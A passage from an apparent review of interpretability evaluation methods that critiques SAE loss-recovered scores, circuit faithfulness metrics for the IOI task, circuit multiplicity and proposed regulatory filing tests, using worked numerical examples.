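| Dense, equally wide layers | 0.667 | 0.33 |
| Sparse | 0.866 | 0.73 |

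The sparse model's confidence interval is 0.82 to 0.91, well above 0.72, the highest upper bound for any dense model. The researchers describe the sparse model's score as 43% higher than the score of a dense model that predicts text equally well. After a correction for guessing, the sparse model's score is about three and a half times as high as the dense model's.

But all four models had been trained, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 0.866 comes from learning and how much from allowing only eight active neurons. Given the Pythia results, a sparse model with random weights might also have many neurons that respond to single tokens and are easy to describe.

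Bricken and colleagues tried sparse models before turning to SAEs, but gave up on them because individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. In their toy example of why this happens, a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and has to predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If the neuron is on for one of the four cases, the model always gets that case right and has to guess among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for two cases, the model always has to guess between two tokens, but the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model does better when its neuron mixes two meanings.

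The two findings can both be true. The 2026 study chose activating passages in proportion to how strongly they activate the neuron, so a second meaning that produces only weak activations would rarely appear in the test.

Researchers can also use the sparse model to test SAEs on real language, because its neurons are known in advance. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of one layer, with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. On average, the closest SAE direction had a cosine similarity of 0.465 with a real neuron's direction. Random directions would give about 0.23, so the SAE did better than chance, but most of its directions were far from exact. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709.

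### Profiles with built-in null baselines

Wilam (2026) handles null baselines more carefully in *Calibrated concept profiles* than most interpretability work does. The method measures how strongly each neuron responds to a named concept. Wilam used it to study Python constructs, such as the `for` loop, in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 neurons in the layers studied.

The inputs come from a program that writes short pieces of code. It chooses variable names, length, nesting and surrounding code at rates measured in about 253,000 real Python files, and it records every choice. For each construct, it writes 720 prompts that contain the construct and 720 that contain the same word in another role, such as "for" inside a comment. In simplified form, a neuron's value for the construct is

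(average activation with the construct − average with the word in another role) ÷ ordinary spread

where the ordinary spread is how much that neuron varies on everyday code at the same kind of position. A value of 2 means that the neuron responds to a `for` loop by two of its ordinary spreads more than it does to the word alone. This gives every neuron a meaningful unit, which the 0.16 cutoff in CLIP-Dissect lacked.

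To measure noise, the program writes the set of prompts twice, with new names and surroundings each time. The two profiles (lists of values for all the neurons) had a median cosine similarity of 0.986. They were far more stable than the automated feature scores that changed with every random draw of passages.

To see how large a profile the calculation produces by chance, Wilam shuffled the labels, mixing prompts that had the construct with prompts that didn't. For each of the 31 constructs tested, the real profile was at least 7 times as large as the 95th percentile of the profiles from shuffled labels, and typically 10.7 times.

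The method still needs a cutoff to turn a profile into a list of neurons. It takes the top 5% (7,373 neurons) and compares the lists from the two sets of prompts.

| | Share of neurons that appear on both lists |
|---|---|
| Two random lists | 0.05 |
| Untrained model | 0.28 |
| Trained model | 0.84 |

The top 5% cutoff is as arbitrary as an overlap of 0.04 or an explanation score of 0.8. The rule assigns 7,373 neurons to every construct, whether the model uses 50 neurons for it or 50,000, so it can't show how many neurons are involved. But the agreement between two lists has a known chance level, which depends on the cutoff. With a top 1% cutoff, two random lists would share 1% of their neurons on average.

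The untrained model is a more demanding baseline than random lists because the two sets of prompts share the same basic code patterns, and a random network responds to these consistently. A simple classifier that uses the untrained model's neurons can distinguish the construct from the same word in another role with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. The choice of baseline matters little here, since the trained model's corrected agreement is 0.83 against random lists and 0.78 against the untrained model.

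The choice of baseline matters more for smaller overlaps. The lists for `for` loops and for the "for" in Python's list comprehensions share about a quarter of their neurons. Wilam describes this as five times chance, which is true if chance means the overlap between random lists. But two lists for a single construct in an untrained model share 28%, so comparing these two constructs in the untrained model as well would be more informative.

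The listed neurons do affect the model's predictions. Wilam set them to zero for 16 constructs and measured the loss at places where Python's grammar determines the next token. The loss rose by a median of 0.40 more than after removing equally many random neurons, and the effect was in the expected direction for 14 of the 16 constructs. Huang and colleagues had found no such advantage on most tasks when they used GPT-4's explanations to choose neurons.

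Several choices still affect the result. Changing the mix of names, lengths and surroundings moves a typical profile more than twice as much as writing new prompts does. Measuring the ordinary spread over broader kinds of position replaces 13% to 27% of the listed neurons. The two sets of prompts also share their basic code patterns, so the difference between them understates the noise. Wilam reports all of this, and also that the results cover only one model and one programming language. The method can test only concepts that somebody has named in advance, so it would miss unanticipated mechanisms.

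## Loss recovered as a measure of how much is explained

Researchers usually use loss recovered to estimate how much of a model's work a set of interpretable units does, because a list of the units doesn't show this. They run the model with a sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Bricken and colleagues' 79% is a loss recovered figure, and some later SAEs score above 98%.

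### How the calculation works

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its cross-entropy loss on one token is

loss = −ln(probability of the token that actually came next)

Loss is measured in nats. If the model gives the right token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69 nats, and if it gives 1%, the loss is 4.6 nats. A model's loss on a text is the average over all the tokens.

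Loss recovered combines three such averages:

loss recovered = (loss with activations deleted − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with activations deleted − original loss)

Deleting usually means setting the activations to zero. An SAE that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.

Variance explained is a related measure that ignores the model's predictions. It compares the reconstruction errors with the ordinary variation in the activations:

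variance explained = 1 − Σ Var(x − x̂) ÷ Σ Var(x)

where x is one number in the layer's list of activations, x̂ is its reconstruction, and the sums run over the whole list. The two measures can disagree, because a model may be very sensitive to a small error in one direction and barely affected by a large error in another.

The 79% came from a dictionary of 4,096 features. With 131,072 features, Bricken and colleagues recovered 94.5%, so 32 times as many features reduced the unrecovered share from 21% to 5.5%. They warned of a long tail, with each further gain requiring more features than the last. If the unrecovered share kept shrinking at the same rate, reducing it to 1% would take about 11 million features for a layer of 512 neurons. Two data points are too few for a forecast, so this estimate only illustrates how long the tail could be.

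Bricken and colleagues said the question they were least able to answer was how complete their features were. They still thought the 79% measured something real, because removing individual features, such as the one for Arabic script, changed the model's predictions as they expected.

### The damage from deletion

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 nats. Its loss rises to 3 when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and to 13 when the activations are deleted. Loss recovered is then (13 − 3) ÷ (13 − 2), or 91%. If a milder baseline with a loss of 7 is used instead of deletion, loss recovered falls to (7 − 3) ÷ (7 − 2), or 80%, even though the reconstruction still adds 1 nat of loss.

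One way to get a milder baseline is to replace each activation with its average over many texts. Suppose this gives the loss of 7. The averages are the same whatever the model is reading, so they contain no information about the text. The 91% is much less impressive than it sounds, because these averages would recover 55% of the loss on the scale that starts from 13. Even a model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.8 and recover 20%.

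The size of the damage also depends on where the SAE is. Bricken and colleagues deleted the activations of one layer of neurons, and their model could still use its attention block. Many later SAEs reconstruct the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed up to that point. Setting it to zero leaves the later layers with almost no information. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* points out that even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can then get a high score. A score of 98% on a residual stream may be no better than 79% on a layer of neurons.

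The baseline matters less in comparisons between SAEs. If two SAEs reconstruct the same layer and researchers test them on the same text, the one with the lower loss scores higher under any baseline, but the size of its lead depends on the baseline. Reducing the loss from 3 nats to 2.5 adds 4.5 percentage points with a baseline of 13 nats and 10 points with a baseline of 7.

### Loss as an amount of training compute

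*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, a paper from OpenAI, prefers to report how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as the model with the sparse autoencoder inserted. Researchers can read this amount off a plot of loss against training compute, because language models improve fairly predictably as training compute increases.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on the residual stream of GPT-4 about five sixths of the way through the model. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. A footnote gives the conventional figure for the same SAE, 98.2% of the loss recovered.

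Both figures can be true because large increases in compute buy small reductions in loss. Suppose that cutting compute to a tenth raises the loss by 12%, which is in the range that studies of language models have found. For the invented model with a loss of 2, the measures then compare like this:

| Loss with the reconstruction | Recovered, baseline 13 | Recovered, baseline 7 | Equivalent training compute |
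|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 99.5% | 99% | 61% |
| 2.24 | 97.8% | 95% | 10% |
| 2.5 | 95.5% | 90% | 1% |
| 3 | 91% | 80% | 0.03% |

The second row is close to the GPT-4 result. The last row is the earlier example, in which a reconstruction that recovers 91% of the loss leaves the model performing as if it had received less than a thousandth of its training.

The compute measure is better than loss recovered at showing whether the damage is serious, and it doesn't need a deletion baseline. But it needs a reliable curve of loss against compute, which is expensive to produce and which outside researchers may not have for a given model. The result is also sensitive to that curve. If a tenfold cut in compute raised the loss by only 6%, the figure in the second row would be 1% instead of 10%.

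The 10% also doesn't mean that the features explain a tenth of GPT-4. A model trained with a tenth of the compute can have the same average loss as GPT-4 with imperfectly reconstructed activations, yet the two can fail on different text.

### What recent SAE work reports

The zero baseline is still common. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses it to calculate loss recovered. The paper describes the trade-off between sparsity and accurate reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluating an SAE. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), Chanin calls SAEBench the de facto standard, although his audit found two of SAEBench's other metrics too unreliable to use. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) uses the same formula but calls it the "CE loss score".

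In November 2026, *From States to Dynamics* used the zero baseline to compare eight types of SAE on a model that plays Othello. To find the best settings for each type, the study averaged four metrics with equal weight, including loss recovered and variance explained. So loss recovered can affect which SAEs researchers study, even when it isn't the main result.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, which covers Google's December 2025 release of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report the increase in loss in nats, without dividing it by the damage from deletion. They also report the share of variance left unexplained, measured against a baseline that always predicts the average activation. They note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of SAE quality, and their list of open problems includes "how much" SAEs miss and how much that matters in practice.

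The raw increase in loss is the best of these numbers to publish, since anyone who also knows the original loss can convert it to another scale. Readers still need context to interpret it, such as where in the model the SAE was applied. McDougall and colleagues found consistently larger increases for SAEs on the residual stream than for SAEs on the output of a single component, even though both left a roughly similar share of variance unexplained.

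*Qwen-Scope* (2026) presents a collection of SAEs for the Qwen models and justifies the collection partly by its practical uses in model development. Unlike the reconstruction measures, a practical test gives evidence about whether the features are useful for a particular task.

### What the reconstruction misses

The missing 2% or 20% might not matter much if it were random noise. In *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, Gurnee (2024) tested whether the error behaves like random noise in GPT-2 small. He replaced the model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and then with random points at the same distance from the original activations. For each replacement, he measured the KL divergence, which is how far the model's whole set of next-token probabilities moves.

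In the residual stream, the SAE's errors changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as random errors of the same size. For SAEs on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was 0.9 to 1.7. The whole distribution had shifted, so the gap wasn't caused by a few terrible reconstructions. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced the activations at only one token.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison with random errors. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a random error mostly points in directions that make little difference to the model. They built a more realistic error by taking the difference between two other activations, either real ones or artificial ones with similar statistics, and scaling it to the size of the SAE's error. Compared with these errors,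 the SAE's errors were generally not unusually harmful, though the result varied between layers.

SAE errors don't seem especially damaging for their size, since they usually do about as much damage as errors of the same size that vary the way real activations do. But they do much more damage than completely random noise, so "90% of variance explained" doesn't mean the other 10% is random noise.

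Gurnee also noticed that loss recovered can miss changes in the predictions. Suppose the next word is "blue". The original model gives "blue" a probability of 20% and "grey" 70%. With the reconstruction, "blue" still gets 20%, but "green" gets 70%. The loss is 1.61 nats in both cases, so loss recovered is 100%, although the model's most likely next word has changed. KL divergence would show the difference.

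Part of what is missing may be features that a larger dictionary would find. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) looked for these features by trying to predict an SAE's error from the original activations with a linear rule, which is a weighted sum of the activations with fixed weights. Because features are directions, a linear rule should be able to predict much of the error that comes from missing features.

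The rule predicted about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The predicted part is the linear error, and the rest is the nonlinear error. In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, larger dictionaries reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant, as long as the number of active features stayed the same. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly.

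Engels and colleagues then trained new SAEs on each kind of error. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, while the SAE for the linear error left 54%. The nonlinear error's features also scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear error contains fewer undiscovered features. Using a better method to choose which features are active, while keeping the same dictionary, hardly reduced the nonlinear error.

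Both kinds of error added to the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear error matters too. If it stays constant, the extrapolation to 11 million features is too optimistic, and no dictionary of this kind would recover all of the loss without more active features per token. Allowing more active features reduces the nonlinear error but gives a person more to interpret for every token.

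Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. A larger dictionary may therefore improve the average while the same text remains the worst reconstructed.

### A behaviour on one token in a million

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one token in a million, and the SAE's reconstruction loses the behaviour completely. Each time, the probability of the dangerous token falls by a factor of about 22,000, which costs 10 nats. The effect on the average loss is

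10 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats.

With an original loss of 2 and a deletion baseline of 13, an SAE that would have recovered 99.5% of the loss now recovers 99.49991%, and no paper reports enough decimal places to show the difference.

A reconstruction with a loss of 2.24 recovers 97.8%, and the remaining gap of 0.24 nats could come from the complete loss of 24,000 different behaviours, each as rare as the one above. That number is a maximum, not an estimate, because most of a real gap probably comes from small errors on ordinary text. But the score doesn't show whether a gap comes from those small errors or from lost behaviours.

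Loss recovered can be much lower if researchers measure the loss only on the tokens where the behaviour occurs. Suppose the original model has a loss of 0.1 on those tokens, because it reliably produces the behaviour, while the reconstruction has a loss of 10.1 and deletion gives 13. Loss recovered is then (13 − 10.1) ÷ (13 − 0.1), or 22%, for an SAE that scores over 99% on average.

Ordinary test sets may not contain a given behaviour. McDougall and colleagues used 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens. A behaviour that occurs on one token in a million would appear about twice on average in that sample, with a 12% chance of not appearing at all. The text also came from the same kind of data as the model's original training, so a behaviour that appears only when the model runs as an agent, for example, could be missing however large the sample.

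It would help to publish the worst errors as well as the average. Gurnee gives the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence, the level that only one token in 1,000 exceeds. This helps detect fairly rare errors, but a failure on one token in a million is a thousand times too rare to affect it. For a behaviour like that, researchers would need to collect examples and test them separately, which they can only do if they already know what to look for.

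### A perfect copy explains nothing

The reconstruction might also preserve the rare behaviour without anyone noticing, since even an exact copy of the activations would recover 100% of the loss. SAEs are supposed to be easier to read than a copy because they use only a few features at a time, but sparsity alone doesn't guarantee an explanation. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* describes an extreme case, an infinitely large dictionary with one active feature per token. It could contain a separate feature for every possible list of activations and reconstruct all of them perfectly, while being "completely structure-less and uninteresting". This lookup table would be no easier to read than the activations themselves.

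High scores are also easier to get with less sparsity. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an SAE trained on 500 million tokens recovered 99.7% of the loss, but with about 1,900 active features per token. Someone using it to explain a single prediction would have that many features to consider. The target for the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 is between 10 and 150 active features per token.

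An SAE trained on a random 5 million tokens, a hundredth of the data, recovered 99.5% of the loss. The SAE trained on more data left about 40% less unrecovered, though the two scores look almost the same. It also scored higher on an automated interpretability test, at 0.689 compared with 0.648. When scores are this close to 100%, publishing the unrecovered share would make the differences easier to see.

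An SAE can reconstruct a layer well without finding the right features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that with limited training, the reconstruction can seem to have stopped improving while the directions from different training runs are still barely more alike than random ones. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, three of the four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance but found fewer than a tenth of the true features. If two SAEs reconstruct a layer equally well from different features, the score doesn't show which features the model uses.

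A more direct test is to predict each feature's activation from its written explanation, rebuild the layer from those predictions, and measure the loss recovered. Vague or wrong explanations would then lower the score. Bricken and colleagues suggested this in 2023 but estimated that the simplest version, with 100,000 features, would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single text of 4,096 tokens.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested a low-compute version on GPT-2 small. Its explanations were short token patterns, some with gaps that any token could fill. The predictions were better than with explanations based only on pairs of neighbouring tokens, and they improved with larger and sparser dictionaries. Such patterns can't express most of what a person would mean by an explanation, but errors in them can at least affect the loss.

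EleutherAI's *Generating text using NL to simulate activations* found that replacing a whole layer with predictions from ordinary-language explanations severely damaged the model. The explanations identified fewer than half of the active features and weren't good enough to predict how active those features were. The model could sometimes still write coherent text because the explanations did identify most of the highly active features. This result is much less favorable than 98% or 99% of the loss recovered, and it is a much better measure of what the explanations contain.

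A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, does not use a dictionary. One language model describes a list of activations in words, and a second rebuilds the activations from the description alone. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026) reports that these descriptions explained 70% of the variance in a Qwen model's activations, close to the 75% that Anthropic achieved with more data.

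This test is more demanding than ordinary reconstruction because all the information has to pass through human-readable text. But the second model can use the text even if it isn't true. In one set of initial training data, every description included a sentence about destroying Carthage. Because the sentence never changes, it carries no information about the activations, so the second model could learn to ignore it and the variance explained could stay at 70%. A false statement could even raise the score if the first model made it consistently enough for the second to learn what it stood for.

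## How much of a behaviour a circuit explains

Loss recovered is an average over all the text that a model predicts, while circuit research looks at a single behaviour. The best-known percentage in circuit research comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small continues text such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the correct name, "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The paper found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that achieves 87% of the full model's performance.

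### What the 87% divides by what

A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out any that appear twice, and writing down the one left. Wang and colleagues found groups of heads that roughly match these steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

They found the heads by working backwards from the output with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a sentence about Mary and John, but replaced one head's output along a particular route with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If this weakened the model's preference for "Mary", the head carried information that matters for the task. They then looked for the heads that influence that head, and so on.

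Performance here means the logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". For the full model, it averages 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". To test the circuit, the researchers replaced the output of everything outside it, at the level of heads, with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so

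faithfulness = 3.10 ÷ 3.56 = 87%.

This number depends on the scale. The circuit's logit difference of 3.10 is 87% of the full model's, but it makes "Mary" about 22 times as likely as "John", which is only 63% of the full model's odds. Both scales compare only the two names. The full model gives the right name an average probability of 49%, and most of the rest goes to other words.

The circuit also depends on the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the model's layers of neurons running as normal. When they removed all the neuron layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task. The 87% figure therefore measures the 26 heads working together with all the model's neurons, whose role the explanation doesn't cover.

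### A simpler circuit with a higher score

Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit with half as many heads. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, a gap of about 3%, compared with 13% for the larger circuit. It is still a worse explanation, because it leaves out heads that the researchers knew about. Some of these push against the correct name, and others are backups that take over if the main copying heads fail. When the researchers removed all the main copying heads, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

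To check for missing parts, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared their behaviour. The 26-head circuit still matched the model well when they removed random heads or whole groups, and the simpler circuit matched it much less well. But when they searched for the most damaging combination, they found heads whose removal made the 26-head circuit and the model differ by 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

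Wang and colleagues' third test checks that every head in a circuit contributes something. Passing all three tests still doesn't guarantee a sensible circuit. Niels and Iván show this with a toy model in *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics*. One component does the whole task, while two others always output −1 and +1 and cancel out. The first component alone passes every test, but so does the circuit with all three, because removing just one of the useless pair ruins the result.

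The IOI circuit led to a successful prediction. Because it relies on detecting repeated names, the researchers expected the model to make more errors when both names appear twice. On such sentences, GPT-2 small rated the wrong name as more likely 23% of the time, compared with less than 1% on the original sentences. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit, but the result is better evidence of understanding than the 87% figure.

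### Six choices about ablation

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices researchers make when testing a circuit by ablation, including whether to ablate whole heads or single connections, what to replace the original activations with, and whether to ablate at every position in the text. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination of these choices.

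Miller and colleagues then repeated the test of the IOI circuit with other choices.

| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Rises to nearly 150% |
| Use activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Falls |
| Ablate the rest of the model at every position | Falls |
| Average over more sentences | Rises |
| Calculate a percentage for each sentence, then average | Rises |

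The first change matters most, because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of heads and the connections between them. Ablating whole heads leaves in place the connections between the circuit's heads that aren't part of the circuit. Removing those connections too tests the hypothesis more accurately, and the isolated circuit then prefers the correct name about one and a half times as strongly as the full model does. This score of 150% is no better than 50%, because both are equally far from the full model's 100%.

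The order of averaging can move a score from one side of 100% to the other. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit's is 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 80%. Dividing for each sentence first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%.

Real sentences vary far more than this. An online summary of the work, also titled *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, reports scores above 10,000% for some sentences and few close to 100%, so the average of 87% describes hardly any individual sentence. An average is also the wrong statistic for finding where a circuit fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) instead tested the IOI circuit and two others on the inputs where circuit and model differ most.

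Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly defines the task, so agreeing on one kind of ablation is not enough. If researchers replace the rest of the model's outputs with averages over similar sentences, those averages still contain whatever the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. The circuit then only has to select the name. If they use zeros instead, the circuit also has to determine that a name is needed. These are different behaviours, and there is no reason to expect the same circuit for both.

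Miller and colleagues tested this idea on tiny models whose programs are known because researchers compiled them into the weights. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to do poorly on these models. However, the list of correct connections assumed an ablation that sets the rest of the model's outputs to zero, while the methods replaced those outputs with activations from other inputs. When the researchers used the same ablation for both, all three methods found the circuits perfectly. A faithfulness score can therefore be informative if researchers specify the ablation along with the task.

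### Many perfect circuits

Even under a well-chosen ablation, more than one circuit may score 100%. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly on their own.

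The researchers then tried to interpret each circuit as a series of simple logical steps. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by looking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". None of the networks they trained had exactly one interpretation consistent with its activations. Each perfect circuit had 535.8 on average, for a total of over 45,000.

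Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether having many valid circuits for one behaviour is a problem. Physicists can describe the same motion with two formulations of mechanics and get the same predictions, and an engineer may only need an explanation that lets them control a model. Whether it matters for safety depends on the claim. If every valid circuit predicts that a model will refuse a dangerous request, it doesn't matter which one is right. But finding one circuit out of thousands doesn't show that the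 model has no other route to the dangerous behaviour.

These networks are tiny and the tasks are simple, so the counts can't be transferred to language models. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### A filing test for circuits

Whether two analysts would find the same circuit could matter to regulators. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation describing "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". It also gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation. The Act doesn't require circuits, but Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, considers them an obvious source of evidence and asks whether competent analysts with the same system and software would file compatible statements. The question is not yet urgent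 because, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for one large group of high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

Mahale used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and varied seven choices:

- what the automatic search for a circuit tries to optimise
- the kind of ablation
- the altered sentences that supply replacement activations
- the metric for evaluating the circuit
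- the cutoff that determines the circuit's size
- the version of the prompts
- the random sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. One of the seven search objectives crashed, which left 15,840 combinations of options (specifications), of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a statement about which layers are most involved and how large the circuit is.

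| Statement | Share of the 7,561 |
|---|---|
| Early layers, large circuit | 41.1% |
| Late layers, small circuit | 28.5% |
| Late layers, medium circuit | 8.7% |
| Six other statements | 21.7% |

The two most common statements contradict each other about where the model does the task. To summarise the disagreement, Mahale calculated a flip rate, the probability that two randomly chosen specifications lead to different statements:

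flip rate = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) ÷ N(N − 1)

where n is the number of specifications that lead to a particular statement, N is the total, and the sum runs over all the statements. The flip rate was 73.2%. With nine possible statements, it couldn't have been much above 89%.

Mahale proposes that a statement is fit for filing at a tolerance of α if its share of the specifications is at least 1 − α. The study used tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The most common statement had a share of 41%, so it failed at all three tolerances.

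The tolerance is another cutoff, but 41% is so far below 80% that the exact choice hardly matters here. It matters more for the study's simplest statement, a version for affected people with only two possible values. The most common value had a share of 73%, which fails at a tolerance of 20% but would pass at 30%.

A company could also pass the test with a statement too vague to be useful, such as "The model uses several layers", which would probably be true of nearly every circuit. Mahale requires the company to list the analytic options a competent analyst could defend, with a citation for each, but a regulator would still have to check whether the list is too short. The test measures agreement, and analysts can agree on a statement that is wrong.

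### How the size rule discards circuits

The version of GPT-2 small that Mahale analysed has 32,491 connections between components. An analyst has to decide how many of them to include in the circuit, and in this study that number depended on a cutoff for the evaluation metric. Mahale gives no formula, but a rule of this kind typically keeps the smallest circuit whose score reaches the cutoff. If no circuit reaches it, the specification produces no circuit. This happened to 52% of the specifications, but the rate varied widely between metrics.

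| Metric | Specifications that produced no circuit |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 77.9% |

Comprehensiveness usually measures how much performance a model loses without the circuit, while sufficiency measures how much performance the circuit achieves alone. A behaviour is much easier to break than to sustain. Removing ten important connections may stop the model from producing the right name, but those ten are unlikely to produce it without the other 32,481. This is probably why almost every specification passed on comprehensiveness and fewer than a quarter passed on sufficiency.

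The uneven losses affect the results because comprehensiveness makes up 52% of the surviving specifications instead of the planned 25%. Mahale found that if every analyst used the same metric, the flip rate would fall from 73.2% to 59.4%, a larger reduction than from fixing any of the other six choices. But the 59.4% figure covers all pairs of specifications that share a metric, and 77% of those pairs used comprehensiveness, so it is weak evidence of how often statements would flip if a regulator required sufficiency.

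### Circuits of equal size

Mahale reports that the median pair of circuits shares 4% of its connections, measured as intersection over union. This figure is low mostly because the circuits differ in size, rather than because they disagree. They range from 10 to 10,000 connections, and even if a circuit of 10 lies entirely inside one of 10,000, their overlap is only 0.1%. The highest overlap each pair could have had can be calculated from the number of circuits of each size. The median of these maximums is 5%, so a median of 4% is close to the highest possible value.

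The high end of the overlap scale provides better evidence of disagreement. About 21% of the pairs are equal in size and could overlap completely, but only 1% of all pairs overlap by more than 80%.

Comparing only circuits of equal size also lowers the flip rate, from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes have a flip rate of 42%, so the search finds something that random selection doesn't. As with features, a random baseline changes how the score should be interpreted. Here is the comparison at some of the sizes.

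| Connections in the circuit | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 73% |
| 100 | 58% | 66% |
| 500 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

The 27% flip rate is an average over circuit sizes with very different results. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always lead to the same statement, but so do random ones, because they touch every component of the model. Without these two sizes, the flip rate is 45% for discovered circuits and 70% for random ones. The discovered circuits are more stable than random ones only up to 200 connections. Between 500 and 2,000, the random circuits agree more often because they touch nearly every component, so their agreement isn't a sign of quality.

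Different circuits might still do the same thing. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) warns against using overlap in place of measuring faithfulness, since two circuits can overlap equally well with a reference circuit without being equally faithful. Mahale therefore checked which sentences each circuit got right. On average, two circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, but chance would produce almost all of this agreement given how often each circuit is right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015.

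This result is weaker than it looks for the smallest circuits, which were right about 51% of the time, roughly what guessing between the two names would achieve. There is no reason to expect two circuits that can't do the task to succeed on the same sentences, and a careful analyst probably wouldn't report either one. A third of the 7,561 circuits have only ten connections, so a study that first excluded circuits that fail at the task might find more agreement. That might still not be enough, since statements also flipped in more than half of the pairs at 1,000 and 2,000 connections.

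The study also covers only one model and one task. Mahale has published a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M, including what would count as a failure to replicate. The experiment had not been run when the paper came out in August 2026. Larger models have more components, so their circuits could agree more or less than these do.

### Certifying the parts of a circuit

Some of the instability comes from the examples that researchers use to find a circuit. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) present a method that guarantees a small change to the examples won't change the result. They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random share of the examples. A component goes into the circuit if nearly all the runs include it, and stays out if nearly all exclude it. If the runs disagree, the method marks the component as uncertain and leaves it out.

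The number of changed examples that the guarantee covers is

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

where τ is the share of runs that must agree and p is the probability of deleting each example. For image models, Anani and colleagues normally use a τ of 0.95 and a p of 0.6, so r is 1. The circuit is then guaranteed, with 99.9% confidence, to stay the same if someone adds, removes or replaces one example. To cover five changes with the same τ, each run would have to delete about 89% of the examples, which only works with a large enough collection.

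On the IOI task, the certified circuit identified the right name every time with 13% of the model's connections, while the circuit found by ordinary search needed 30%. Removing unstable components therefore made the circuit smaller without reducing accuracy.

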